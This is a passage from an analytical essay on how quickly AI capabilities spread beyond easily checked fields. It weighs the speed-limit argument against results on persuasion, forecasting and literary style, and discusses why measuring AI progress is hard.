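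A direct test would take two copies of the same pretrained model, train one on mathematics and code, and compare how well both persuade, write and plan research. Any improvement would come from the added training. Comparing finished commercial models can't isolate this effect, because companies change the pretraining data, model size and use of human ratings at the same time.

### Replies to the speed-limit argument

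The speed-limit argument holds that AI has to learn consequential tasks by doing them in the real world. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their case for slow effects on jobs in terms of diffusion. Even after AI gains an ability, companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. These delays would remain even if AI could learn every task instantly, so slow adoption is not evidence that AI learns slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it.

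Two predictions in their original essay come closer to testing whether noise limits AI. According to the excerpts in Second Thoughts, the essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Its argument was that human performance at both is already close to the limit set by chance.

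Hackenburg and colleagues' results weaken that reasoning. AI moved opinions about 55% further than elite debaters did, so the debaters can't have been close to the limit of persuasion in text conversations about policy. But the results don't refute the prediction as worded, because changing one's mind about a policy or giving to charity is not clearly against one's own interests. The Metaculus win doesn't settle the forecasting prediction either, because beating individual entrants in one season is easier than consistently beating trained teams.

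Critics of the speed limit also argue that more capable systems will need fewer real trials. Second Thoughts describes the view that an AI with superhuman coding skills might develop general abilities that work in other fields with little further feedback. It adds that large numbers of AI researchers could watch experiments closely and stop the bad ones early. This would let the same research budget fund more experiments, but the successful ones would not finish any sooner.

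Much of this disagreement concerns two uses of trials. A learner needs some trials to acquire a skill, and the people who rely on the learner need others to confirm that it performs well. Suppose transfer let a diagnostic system learn from 100 patients instead of 100,000. Showing that it misses 1% of cases, compared with 2% for doctors, would still take about 2,300 cases each for the system and the doctors. If a missed diagnosis becomes apparent only after a year, the test will take at least a year however capable the system is.

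Greater ability therefore speeds up learning more than it speeds up proof. The speed-limit argument is strongest where mistakes are serious and people insist on evidence before they rely on a system. It is weaker for what AI can do in a laboratory, and the limit offers little protection if companies or governments don't wait for the evidence.

### Effort and measurement

AI companies have good reasons to invest in tasks that are easy to check, because on those tasks they can see whether their training methods work and can advertise the results. Some of the progress in mathematics and code may therefore reflect more money and attention, rather than feedback that makes each trial more useful.

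If lack of attention is the explanation, a determined effort could produce rapid progress in neglected fields. Chakrabarty and colleagues' work on literary style gives some support to this view, since training ChatGPT on authors' complete works was enough to reverse expert readers' preference for human-written excerpts. But this worked because good examples already existed, so it is weaker evidence about tasks such as running a company, for which few complete records are available.

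Progress is also harder to see where checking is difficult. Suppose a model improves by 20 percentage points in each of two fields, one with a perfect verifier and one where judges' random errors reduce J to 0.2. The measured improvement would be 20 points in the first field and four in the second, so an observer could easily conclude that AI had advanced in the first and stalled in the second.

Measurement can also exaggerate progress. Second Thoughts repeats the original essay's example of the bar exam, on which GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of test takers. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the law and is a poor measure of a lawyer's practical skills, which are harder to test.

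AI performance on long projects is especially hard to measure. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not reported checking whether the agents copied existing code. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. They argue that benchmarks are practically impossible for such tasks, partly because of the cost, and that independent researchers should study individual projects closely instead.

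Persuasion, forecasting and protein structure all looked difficult in some way, but these apparent exceptions also had outcomes that researchers could measure, such as donations for persuasion, events for forecasting and the positions of atoms for protein structure. If AI has improved equally at giving wise advice or choosing worthwhile research questions, that would be much harder to show.
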